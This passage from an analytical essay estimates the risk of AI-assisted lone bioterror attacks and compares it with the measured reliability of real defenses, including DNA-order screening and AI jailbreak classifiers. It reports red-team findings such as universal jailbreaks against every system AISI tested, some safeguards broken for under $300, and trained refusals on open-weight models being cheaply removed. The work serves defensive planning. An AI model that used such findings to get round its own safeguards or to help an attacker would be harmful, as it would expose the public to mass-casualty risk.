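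In the appendix he averages these approaches and gets one attempt per billion person-years, or 0.001 per million. The main table has 0.03 per million for STEM graduates, thirty times as high, and the report does not explain the difference. If 0.001 were right for everyone except biologists, and AI still doubled it, the chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be about 0.28 percent a year. Biologists with doctorates would account for more than four fifths of that.

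Righetti gives biologists ten times the rate of other graduates because they know that such an attack is possible and are more likely to succeed, so they may be more likely to try. Amodei suggests the opposite, that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Four of Righetti's reviewers thought that technically trained people were less likely to radicalize, and two thought they were more likely.

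### The results and two traps

Righetti gave each input a range and drew 100,000 random combinations. The table shows the median result and, in brackets, the range that contains 90 percent of the results.

| Result | Today | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
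| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,000–305,000) |

AI coaching increases the number of capable people elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups in which a smaller share intend to attack. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk today, whereas with AI coaching STEM graduates account for about 60 percent.

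Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion and notes that this meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, he estimates a yearly chance of 1.3 percent and 52,000 expected deaths.

Two problems may mislead a reader who tries to reproduce the results. First, the summary table labels the figures in its operational row as shares "caught or stopped", but they fit the totals better as success rates, and the main text defines the parameter as the share who succeed. Read literally, the summary table gives about 278,000 capable people today, three times the published 89,000. With the success rates from the main text, the inputs multiply to about 98,000, close to the published figure. Second, according to the text beside those rates, Righetti raised the figure for novices to 50 percent, but the table next to it has 26 percent.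 At 50 percent, the yearly risk in the AI scenario would be almost 2 percent.

The second trap is that multiplying the cells does not give the published result. A 0.15 percent chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the published figure is 2,000. They differ because 2.5 million is roughly the mean of a skewed distribution whose median is nearer 1 million, while the published results are medians of the simulation.

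This matters for policy because safety limits should be compared with the mean risk. If the simulated risks in the AI scenario are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the mean yearly chance is about 2.6 percent, two and a half times the median.

### How reliable added defenses must be

Righetti doesn't calculate a required reliability, but his results can go straight into the formula. They already account for today's police, screening of orders and public health measures, so the formula gives the share of epidemics that *added* defenses must prevent. Safeguards on AI models count as added defenses because the AI scenario assumes none.

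Suppose the limit is again a 1 percent chance of any such epidemic in ten years. A yearly chance of 1.05 percent gives 0.106 expected epidemics in a decade, and the limit allows 0.01005, so added defenses must stop about 90 percent of them. The required share is 33 percent at the low end of the range, 0.15 percent a year, and 99.3 percent at the high end, 12.75 percent a year. At the estimated mean of 2.6 percent a year, defenses must stop about 96 percent.

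The low end of the AI range equals today's median. So even without AI coaching, the chance of an epidemic over ten years is 1.5 percent under Righetti's central estimate, and defenses would have to stop a third of what now gets through to meet the limit.

The table below changes one input at a time in the AI scenario and keeps the others at their central values. Multiplying those central values gives a requirement of 91 percent, slightly higher than the simulation's result.

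| Input | Values tried | Required reliability, low value | Required reliability, high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of intent | a tenth of the estimate to ten times | 11% | 99.1% |
| Number of people | ends of Righetti's range | 80% | 96% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success | 1% to 50% | 80% | 97% |
| Operational success | ends of Righetti's range | 79% | 96% |
| Escalation | 10% to 40% | 82% | 96% |

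Four of the inputs move the requirement for added defenses between about 80 and 97 percent. The rate of intent alone can move it from almost nothing to above 99 percent. Deaths per epidemic have no effect because the limit covers epidemics of any size. The requirement also depends heavily on the limit, and would fall to about 7 percent for a government that accepted a 10 percent risk over the decade.

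Raising the rate of intent further in all three groups gives the following results.

| Rate of intent | Yearly chance of an epidemic without added defenses | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 1.05% | 90% |
| Ten times higher | 10% | 99.05% |
| A hundred times higher | 65% | 99.9% |

Rates ten times higher are not far-fetched. The rate for STEM graduates would then be 0.6 per million, close to the rate at which airline pilots have deliberately crashed their planes. For everyone else it would be 0.2 per million, the rate of active shootings among American adults. But those acts take much less preparation than causing an epidemic.

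The historical record is some evidence against the highest estimates. Righetti's inputs for today imply that about 0.008 capable attackers a year would release a virus. If intent were ten times higher, we would expect about 1.5 releases in the past twenty years, with around a 22 percent chance of none. If it were a hundred times higher, we would expect about 15, and having none would be almost impossible. This assumes that as many people were capable throughout those years as are now, which is probably an overestimate. We also can't infer from the record how novices would behave once AI had made them capable.

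Expected deaths rise more than the table suggests when inputs increase together. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates to 10 percent in today's model, expected deaths were below 10,000 a year. Raising only their rate of intent to one per million gave fewer than 33,000, and raising both gave more than 100,000. An AI model that made the work easier could plausibly cause both changes, since people are more willing to start a project they expect to finish.

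### What reviewers and forecasters expected

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, reviewed Righetti's model in March and April 2025. He asked each to spend about five hours on it, and paid the experts $1,000 and the forecasters $400. They gave a range for every input, saw the result the model calculated from their ranges, and then gave an overall judgment that could differ from it. Afterward they saw each other's reasoning and could revise.

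Their median for the AI scenario was a 0.6 percent yearly chance of an epidemic and 8,000 expected deaths, compared with Righetti's 1.05 percent and 14,000. Their range for the yearly chance, 0.1 to 3.3 percent, means defenses would need to be between zero and 97 percent reliable.

The agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasons, which probably drew their answers toward his. Their answers still differed so much that some ranges for the same input did not overlap. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another expected it to have a stronger effect than most people thought.

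A larger survey avoided this problem because its participants had not seen his estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus.

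Most participants expected such abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. So the experts' forecast for 2028 should perhaps have been five times higher, unless the test was a worse guide to real danger than they had assumed.

The survey also asked how much safeguards would help if half of non-experts could make the virus. The median forecast fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent a year if the most capable models were closed, companies protected them against users who try to get around their safety training, and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI added. But 0.4 percent a year is still 3.9 percent over ten years, almost four times the limit used here. The forecast also depends on nobody releasing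 the weights of an equally capable model.

The institute used Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI did not significantly help novices, to see whether people would change their minds. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results were known and 65 of them again afterward. The median forecast of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Virologists predicted the trial's result least accurately. Their median forecast was that 40 percent of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, but only 5 percent did.

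The participants then considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If a quarter of the people with AI finished and only 5 percent of the others did, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7 percent. If half of the novices finished, it was 1.3 percent. The fivefold gain in the first case roughly doubled their estimate. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold gain for graduates, combined with his other changes, multiplies the risk by seven.

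| Estimate | Yearly chance | Required reliability, 1% limit over ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers, today | 0.15% | 33% | GovAI |
| Lone attackers, AI coaching | 1.05% | 90% | GovAI |
| The same, median of 11 reviewers | 0.6% | 83% | GovAI |
| Human-caused epidemic, 2028 | 0.3% | 67% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, if AI enables half of non-experts | 1.25% | 92% | Forecasting Research Institute |
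| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 75% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Human-caused outbreak, after the laboratory trial | 0.2% | 50% | Parry and colleagues |

These estimates cover different things. The two surveys include attacks by states and organizations, as well as accidental laboratory releases, which defenses against attackers would not prevent. Both surveys count epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, and the later one also counts outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Righetti counts only epidemics caused by lone attackers, but includes any that kill at least 10,000 people. His figure for today is half the surveys' baseline, and he thinks this may be partly because the surveys include accidents.

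### What the estimate leaves out

Righetti left out states and larger groups because several studies suggest that they may already be able to make such viruses, so AI would change their prospects less. This makes sense for measuring the effect of an AI model, but it makes his total too low for deciding how much defense a country needs. The 1.05 percent excludes organizations like Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and several trained members, and it excludes attacks with anthrax or chemicals. If groups added another 1 percent a year, the required reliability would rise from 90 to 95 percent, and the defenses would have to stop more capable attackers.

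A more basic complaint is that many of the inputs are guesses. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review published before Righetti's report, found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in the maturity and openness of their methods. Righetti partly addresses this by publishing his reasoning and a calculator that lets readers enter their own numbers, but some of the data he would need don't exist. His range for the rate of intent spans a factor of 100 within each of the two graduate groups, and some experts in the larger survey gave answers implying that one biologist in a thousand would try to make an epidemic weapon in a single year. He set the highest answers aside as probable misunderstandings.

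The forecasters disagreed at least as widely. Before the laboratory trial, the middle half of the 77 participants gave chances from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold spread. No added defenses would be necessary at 0.005 percent, but they would have to stop 90 percent at 1 percent. The spread narrowed after participants saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, though some of the narrowing may have come from people moving toward the group.

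More laboratory trials could narrow the range for laboratory success, and tests of screening could do the same for operational success. Righetti doubts that future research will much reduce the uncertainty about intent, although he thinks governments may hold private information that would help. Intent also affects the answer most, so a planner who waits for a precise estimate before choosing defenses could wait indefinitely.

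## How reliable real defenses are against attackers who adapt

Airlines flew about 40.6 million flights in 2024 and had seven fatal accidents, so 99.99998 percent of flights ended without one. That is nearly seven nines of reliability, and the worked example requires only 2.3. But this figure doesn't measure protection against attacks. The industry counts only accidents, so it excludes an Azerbaijani airliner that crashed that December, apparently after Russian air-defense fire hit it.

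### Why accident records are a poor guide

Regulators accept a design fault that would bring down an airliner only if engineers expect it to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. After a crash, investigators look for the cause and airlines fix it across the fleet. Unlike a mechanical fault, an adaptive adversary studies a defense and changes method in response.

Suppose a building has 1,000 entrances and guards watch 999 of them. The guards' reliability, r, is 99.9 percent against burglars who choose an entrance at random. It is zero against a burglar who can quietly try one entrance after another, because that burglar will always find the unguarded one, after about 500 tries on average.

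Aircraft bombers have behaved like the patient burglar. In 2001, a man boarded a flight to the United States with a hidden bomb, and airports changed their screening. In 2009, another man boarded with a bomb that the new checks did not find. Both bombs malfunctioned, and people on board overpowered the attackers. The faulty bombs lower s, the unopposed success rate, but these failed attacks don't count as successes for the checkpoints.

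### Checkpoints, missiles and filters

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners stopped 4 percent, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 12 percent. A former head of the agency that runs the checkpoints had complained that such testers know the procedures far better than a terrorist would. That is true of most criminals, but a patient attacker can learn a lot by flying often. Nobody has bombed an American airliner since, probably more because few people try than because of the checkpoints.

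Armies report much better figures, though these depend on what they count. Israel says its short-range system, Iron Dome, shoots down about 90 percent of the rockets it engages, which excludes the rockets it ignores because they are heading for empty land. When Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the Israeli military said it and its allies had stopped 99 percent. Most of these were slow drones and cruise missiles, and only about 120 were ballistic missiles, which are much harder to hit. According to American officials, about half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own and at least nine struck Israeli bases. So the defenders stopped perhaps 51 of the 60 that would have arrived, or 85 percent. Israel reported a similar rate, 86 percent, for the ballistic missiles Iran fired in June 2025.

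Interception rates can also fall quickly. The Financial Times calculated from Ukrainian air force data that Ukraine shot down 37 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6 percent in September, after Russia had apparently modified the missiles. Ukraine stopped roughly 80 to 90 percent of long-range drones for most of that year, but Russia launched more than 6,000 drones in July, so at those rates roughly 600 to 1,200 would have gotten through that month.

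The highest figures come from filters against ordinary crime. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At exactly 99.9 percent, about 15 million a day would still arrive. In independent laboratory tests in 2025, most leading antivirus programs blocked over 98 percent of several hundred malicious files and links.

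Engineers can train these filters on billions of attempts, most of them copies of one another, and the first few victims of a new trick help protect everybody else. Nobody defending against a deliberate epidemic has such practice. Filters also do worse when criminals have more at stake in each attempt. British banks stopped 67 percent of attempted unauthorized fraud, by value, in 2024. That figure excludes about £450 million that criminals persuaded customers to send them, which got around the banks' checks on stolen cards and passwords.

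### The DNA order test

Esvelt's laboratory tested how well companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. It ordered DNA from the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and 36 of 38 companies shipped it. Esvelt wrote in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that getting the DNA was surprisingly easy, even from companies that check for hazardous sequences.

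The companies say they did nothing wrong. None of them shipped enough DNA to make the virus, and shipping less than that is legal. Members of the main industry association, who handle an estimated 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis, screen orders voluntarily. Esvelt accepts much of this. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), he points out that many companies screen at their own expense, and he thinks the real problem is that governments don't require security across the industry.

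The objection is a good defense of the companies, but it doesn't improve the estimate of r, because the DNA arrived whether a company made an error or followed an inadequate rule. A narrower limit of the test is that getting DNA is only one of many steps in an attack, so 36 shipments are not 36 successful attacks.

The share of companies that refuse is also the wrong measure of reliability, because a refused customer can try another company. If the result had been reversed, with 36 companies refusing and two shipping, a determined buyer would still have had two suppliers. Screening becomes reliable only when nearly every company does it and a refusal at one alerts the others.

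A 2023 US executive order told agencies to require federally funded buyers to use only suppliers that screen. Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* notes that the government rescinded the order in January 2025.

Nobody knows how accurate nucleic acid screening is across the industry. *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes most systems as improvised by individual companies for their own use. The commercial tools use different algorithms and reference databases, and official guidance is ambiguous about which sequences are risky. Without a common set of test orders, two companies could both report 99 percent accuracy while disagreeing about what to block.

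### What AI classifiers block

People regularly find *jailbreaks*, ways of getting a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many such requests. Classifiers are meant to catch what the model fails to refuse.

In early 2025, Anthropic published a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against a Claude model. Without classifiers, 86 percent of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points but raised computing costs by about 24 percent.

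The company then invited the public to try. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four of them got all eight, at least one with a universal jailbreak. The defense that had stopped more than 95 percent of automated attempts thus failed against a few persistent people. It is somewhat reassuring that so few succeeded, but one person who finds a method can share it with others.

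Classifiers cover only certain subjects, and extending them makes a model worse at some harmless work. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. The software blogger paddo (2026) reported in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on a test of command-line computer work. Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, though the tasks involved no hacking. A developer could stop every dangerous request by refusing everything, so any figure for reliability should come with a figure for harmless work lost.

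Deciding what counts as a failure can be hard. When Anthropic's safeguards intervene, they can hand the task to a weaker model instead of refusing it. In the company's own attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful break happened on the weaker model, according to paddo. An attacker gains little from forbidden answers if the model giving them can't help much. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, proposed grading jailbreaks much as security experts grade software flaws. The grade would depend on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easily others can use it, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). Counting only the serious breaks would give a better estimate of r than counting all of them.

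### What outside testers found

AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But jailbreaking had come to require much more effort. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the biological safeguards of one leading model, and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later.

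The expert got through both times, so r against that expert was zero. The difference in time matters for less skilled people, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer. That is encouraging, but the 10-minute break used a vulnerability that was already public. Once somebody publishes a break, a novice can copy it until the company repairs the flaw.

The improvement was also uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and safeguards outside biology were often much weaker. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, and general ability explained only about a tenth of the differences in robustness between models. Robustness depended on how much work the company had put into its defenses. For open-weight models, anyone can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers.

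In 2025, AISI tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, found dozens of vulnerabilities and helped fix them. But two months after the *Trends Report*, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours experts need to break a model's safeguards may therefore already be a poor measure of how well it is protected.

The gap between companies persisted in 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compared four leading models under identical conditions in July, measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood this test, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. AISI's record suggests that a tester with more time might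 have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol too.

An attacker has no reason to start with the best-defended model. If all four models were equally useful for an attack, AI safeguards in July gave only as much protection as those on the least-defended model, and $300 is a trivial sum for anyone planning a months-long project. A company that doubles its spending on safeguards reduces the number of attackers who use its model, but the total risk may hardly change unless the other companies do the same.

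Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance at 6.2 percent for biological weapons and 5.7 percent for chemical weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and at 1.4 percent for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which would raise scores without making the models safer. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests whether a model keeps refusing under common adversarial techniques while still answering harmless questions. Scores based on common techniques measure protection against people who copy known methods, so they are best read as an upper limit on protection against an attacker who invents new ones.

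On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused general releases because its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei's statement is good evidence that a leading developer thinks the required reliability rises with a model's ability, as the formula implies when N grows. He gave no figure for the standard or for how far short the classifiers fell, so outsiders can't check either.

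### What a rate per attempt leaves out

Tests usually measure the share of single attempts that a defense stops. If k counts each attacker's whole campaign as one attempt, the formula instead requires the share of attackers that the defense stops. These two shares can differ greatly when attackers can easily retry. The table assumes that attempts are independent and that nobody closes the attacker's account.

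| Share of single attempts stopped | Chance that all of 10 attempts fail | Chance that all of 100 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 93.8% (Gemini 4 Neon, biological) | 53% | 0.2% |
| 98.6% (GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical) | 87% | 24% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.995% | 99.95% | 99.5% |

A defense has to stop 99.995 percent of single attempts to stop 99.5 percent of attackers who each try 100 times. Including the repeated tries in k and also lowering r to account for them counts them twice.

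Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker's chances could be better or worse than the table shows. For example, after one universal jailbreak, all later requests get through.

Amodei's main fear is an attacker who needs a model's coaching for weeks or months, and that attacker has to keep getting past the safeguards the whole time. If the company had a 2 percent chance each day of noticing such attackers and permanently shutting them out, only 16 percent would last 90 days. So a defense that often fails in a single conversation could still stop most people who need long coaching, provided they can't move to another model or account.

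### Patching PHP

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Defenders found them before attackers did, and anyone who updated that day was almost completely protected against them.

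It had not changed for everybody else, and attackers could learn from the release where to look. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), news of the flaws had also leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would act before sites were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, SC Media UK reported, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. The absence of such reports after five days doesn't show that most sites had updated, since attackers may not have been ready.

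The reliability of patching is the share of vulnerable servers that have installed the fix when the attack comes. If half of the remaining servers installed it each week, 94 percent would be protected against an attacker who needed four weeks to turn a published fix into a working attack. Only 18 percent would be protected against an attacker who used AI to do it in two days. Reaching 99.5 percent would take nearly eight weeks. Even then, if 10 million servers had started out vulnerable, 50,000 would still be open to an attacker who needs to enter only one and doesn't care which.

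So AI could make patching less reliable just by shortening the time attackers need to prepare. Faster updates would restore the protection, since a system that updates itself overnight is patched before an attacker who needs two days to prepare is ready. But hospitals, factories and power companies often can't update that way, because a bad update could stop equipment people depend on.

### Why 99.9 percent is hard to prove

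Testers need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a defense fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, according to the rule of three.

None of the physical tests described above came close to that. If screeners had caught all 70 undercover testers in 2015, the result would have shown only that checkpoints stop at least 96 percent of such attempts. If all 38 DNA companies had refused, the minimum would have been 92 percent. Tests this small can't show that a defense is very good, though they can reveal a bad one.

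Software is easier to test in bulk, since a machine can produce 3,000 jailbreak attempts in an afternoon, but the attempts must be independent. If they were all variations on 30 basic ideas, and the variations on one idea succeeded or failed together, they would count as 30 tests. Stopping them all would then show only about 90 percent reliability, and it would not show whether the defense could stop a thirty-first idea. Skilled people are better at finding new ideas, but they are slow. If each independent test took an expert seven hours, the time AISI needed for its harder break, 3,000 tests would take one person more than ten working years.

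By then the result would be out of date. Developers replace models every few months, and a change to a classifier can open a new gap. Attackers also improve, as Russia did between August and September 2025, while the defense stays the same. And when testers find a break, the company repairs it, which improves the defense but means the earlier tests no longer describe it exactly.

Even without proving a high reliability figure, a company can still usefully measure how long new testers take to find a break and how quickly its staff notice and repair one. If breaks appear every 30 days on average and the company closes each one in two days, its safeguards are open about 7 percent of the time. An attacker who tries on a random day will be blocked about 93 percent of the time, but one who waits for the next break will face no defense.

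### The figures beside the requirement

The table ranks the measurements, with aviation included for comparison. The measurements use different units, such as missiles, pounds and email messages, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

| Defense | Test and date | What counted as a stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safeguards against AISI's experts | Every system tested, to late 2025 | No universal jailbreak found | 0% |
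| American airport checkpoints | 70 covert tests, reported 2015 | Screeners found the item | 4% |
| DNA suppliers | 38 orders, published 2024 | Company did not ship | 5% |
| Ukraine against ballistic missiles | Wartime data, August and September 2025 | Missile shot down | 37%, then 6% |
| British banks against unauthorized fraud | Industry data, 2024 | Money not lost | 67% |
| Israel against ballistic missiles | Wartime data, April 2024 and June 2025 | Missile did not get through | 85–86% |
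| AI safeguards, single attempts | Gray Swan, November 2026 | Attempt did not break the model | 94–99% |
| Antivirus programs | Laboratory tests, 2025 | Program blocked the file or link | over 98% |
| Gmail's filters | Google's own figure | Filter blocked the message | over 99.9% |
| Airline flights, no attacker | Worldwide record, 2024 | No fatal accident | 99.99998% |

Against attackers who choose their method and can try again, measured defenses have stopped between 0 and about 90 percent of attacks. Higher figures come from single attempts, or from mass crime in which most attackers repeat what others have done. The worked example requires a defense to stop 99.5 percent, and no defense in the table has been shown to do that against attackers who adapt. A defense that fails one time in ten on average lets through 20 times as many attacks as the example allows.

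Righetti's epidemic scenario, in which AI coaches lone attackers, is less demanding. Added defenses would have to stop about 90 percent of the attacks that get past today's police and screening, which is roughly what the best missile defenses achieve. If the share of people who intend such attacks were ten times his estimate, they would have to stop about 99 percent, and only filters and single-attempt tests have produced figures that high. Most of the people in his scenario would be novices, and AI safeguards probably work better against them than they did against AISI's experts, but nobody has published a test that measures how much better.

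## What several layers of defense add up to

Several mediocre defenses in a row could, in principle, let far fewer attackers through than any one of them would alone. Suppose 1,000 attackers, all of whom would otherwise succeed, face three defenses in turn, and each stops 90 percent of the attackers who reach it. The first lets 100 through, the second ten, and the third one. Together they stop 99.9 percent, more than the worked example requires. Engineers call this *defense in depth*. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it when describing their approach to safety, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025).

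The multiplication works only if each layer stops 90 percent of the people who got past the layers before it. People who have beaten one defense are rarely typical attackers, and two defenses may share a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### The beta-factor model

A nuclear plant has backup pumps in case one breaks down. But one flood can disable them all, and a mechanic who misreads the manual may make the same mistake on each. Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modeling them to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

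The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, written β, comes from causes that disable every component at once. If each layer misses an attack with probability f, the chance that all n layers miss it is about

β × f + ((1 − β) × f)^n

The term before the plus sign covers shared failures, and the term after it covers layers that happen to fail separately. Suppose each layer fails to stop one attack in ten, and a tenth of those failures are shared. Shared failures let 1 percent of attacks through, however many layers there are. With two layers, separate failures add 0.81 percent, so the defenses stop 98.2 percent. With three, separate failures add only 0.07 percent, and the defenses stop 98.9 percent.

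| Layers, each stopping 90% | No shared failures | 1% shared | 10% shared | 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Upper limit for any number | 100% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

Three such layers reach the worked example's 99.5 percent only if no more than about 4 percent of failures are shared. If a tenth are shared, adding a fourth layer cuts the proportion of attacks that get through only from 1.07 to 1.01 percent. Halving the shared fraction instead would cut it to 0.59 percent.

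PTC's *Beta Factor Model* leaves out the chance that redundant parts all fail from separate causes. That makes sense for machinery. If a pump fails once in a thousand demands and a tenth of failures are shared, two pumps are over a hundred times as likely to fail from a shared cause as from separate ones. Defenses against attackers fail far more often, so separate failures matter until there are about three layers.

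The model is crude because it assumes that each cause disables either one layer or all of them. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto standard, since the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. However, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments of American commercial reactors mostly use more detailed models, in which a cause can disable some components but not others.

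That difference matters when choosing layers. Suppose two AI filters share a tenth of their failures and together stop 98.2 percent of attacks. Adding a supplier check that stops 90 percent and fails independently of the filters would raise the total to 99.8 percent, while adding a third filter with the same shared weakness would raise it only to 98.9 percent.

### Shared causes in the misuse of AI

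If refusals, classifiers and account monitoring each stop 90 percent of the attackers who use a company's own service, together they might stop 99.9 percent of them. None of the three works against somebody who runs an open-weight model privately. If one attacker in ten does that, the three layers together would stop only about 90 percent of all attackers.

A gap in the law or in the supply chain has the same effect. Screening an order, checking the customer and reporting a suspicious purchase are separate precautions, but an attacker avoids all three by buying from a supplier that takes none of them. Adaptive attackers will look for such a supplier, and if one in five finds one, the three precautions together can stop at most 80 percent of attackers. A β taken from accident records would therefore be far too low, because accidents such as floods don't involve anyone searching for weak points.

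Different suppliers can also share a weakness. Most screening programs compare orders with a list of known dangerous sequences, so a threat missing from the list may pass at every company. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that static lists would be insufficient if novel organisms became relatively easy to design, though it considered that well beyond the AI of the time. In September 2026, Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* was already urging governments to prepare because scientists had used AI to produce novel viruses.

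Defenses built on the same AI model tend to make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters would, because their errors had a correlation of 0.68. If two filters each stopped 90 percent of attacks and their errors had the same correlation, together they would stop 92.9 percent, compared with 99 percent if their errors were independent. The correlation between filters could be higher or lower than the correlation between forecasters.

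Buying the filters from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one dataset. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even across providers and designs. A planner needs to know how often two filters both miss an attack. The 60 percent can't be used as β, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. Two filters that both miss an attack always agree, since a filter can only block an attack or let it through.

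*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment closer to that question, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five of them by majority vote brought less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. The paper also cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which people worked separately from a common specification, yet their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Human reviewers with the same training may therefore miss the same problems too.

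Layers can also fail together without sharing a flaw, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose one attacker in ten is very able, and each layer stops half of the very able attackers and 94.4 percent of the rest, or 90 percent overall. Half of the people who get past the first layer are very able, so the second layer stops only 72 percent of those who reach it, and the third stops 54 percent. Together the three layers stop 98.7 percent of attackers. If an AI model that helped with every step raised the very able share from a tenth to a half, they would stop 93.7 percent.

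### Choosing layers that fail for different reasons

One practical method is to list the shared causes and ask which defenses each would leave standing.

| Shared cause | Defenses it weakens together | Defenses it leaves mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker runs a model privately | Refusals, classifiers, account monitoring | Supplier checks, police, tips from relatives |
| Supplier outside the rules | Order screening, customer checks, reports of odd purchases | AI company monitoring, police |
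| Several filters use one model or one list | Every filter that uses it | Checks on who the customer is |
| Attacker works alone and tells nobody | Tips, informants | Supplier checks, AI company monitoring |

No single defense works in every row, but at least one of supplier checks, AI company monitoring and ordinary policing works in each. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) is a useful starting point because it separates safeguards in the AI system from societal ones outside it, such as physical controls and supply-chain security.

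*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, takes its seven layers from five fields, including aviation safety and cryptography, so that they examine different features of a conversation. Three of the layers still depend on interpreting what the user means, so an attack that gets past one of them may also get past the other two.

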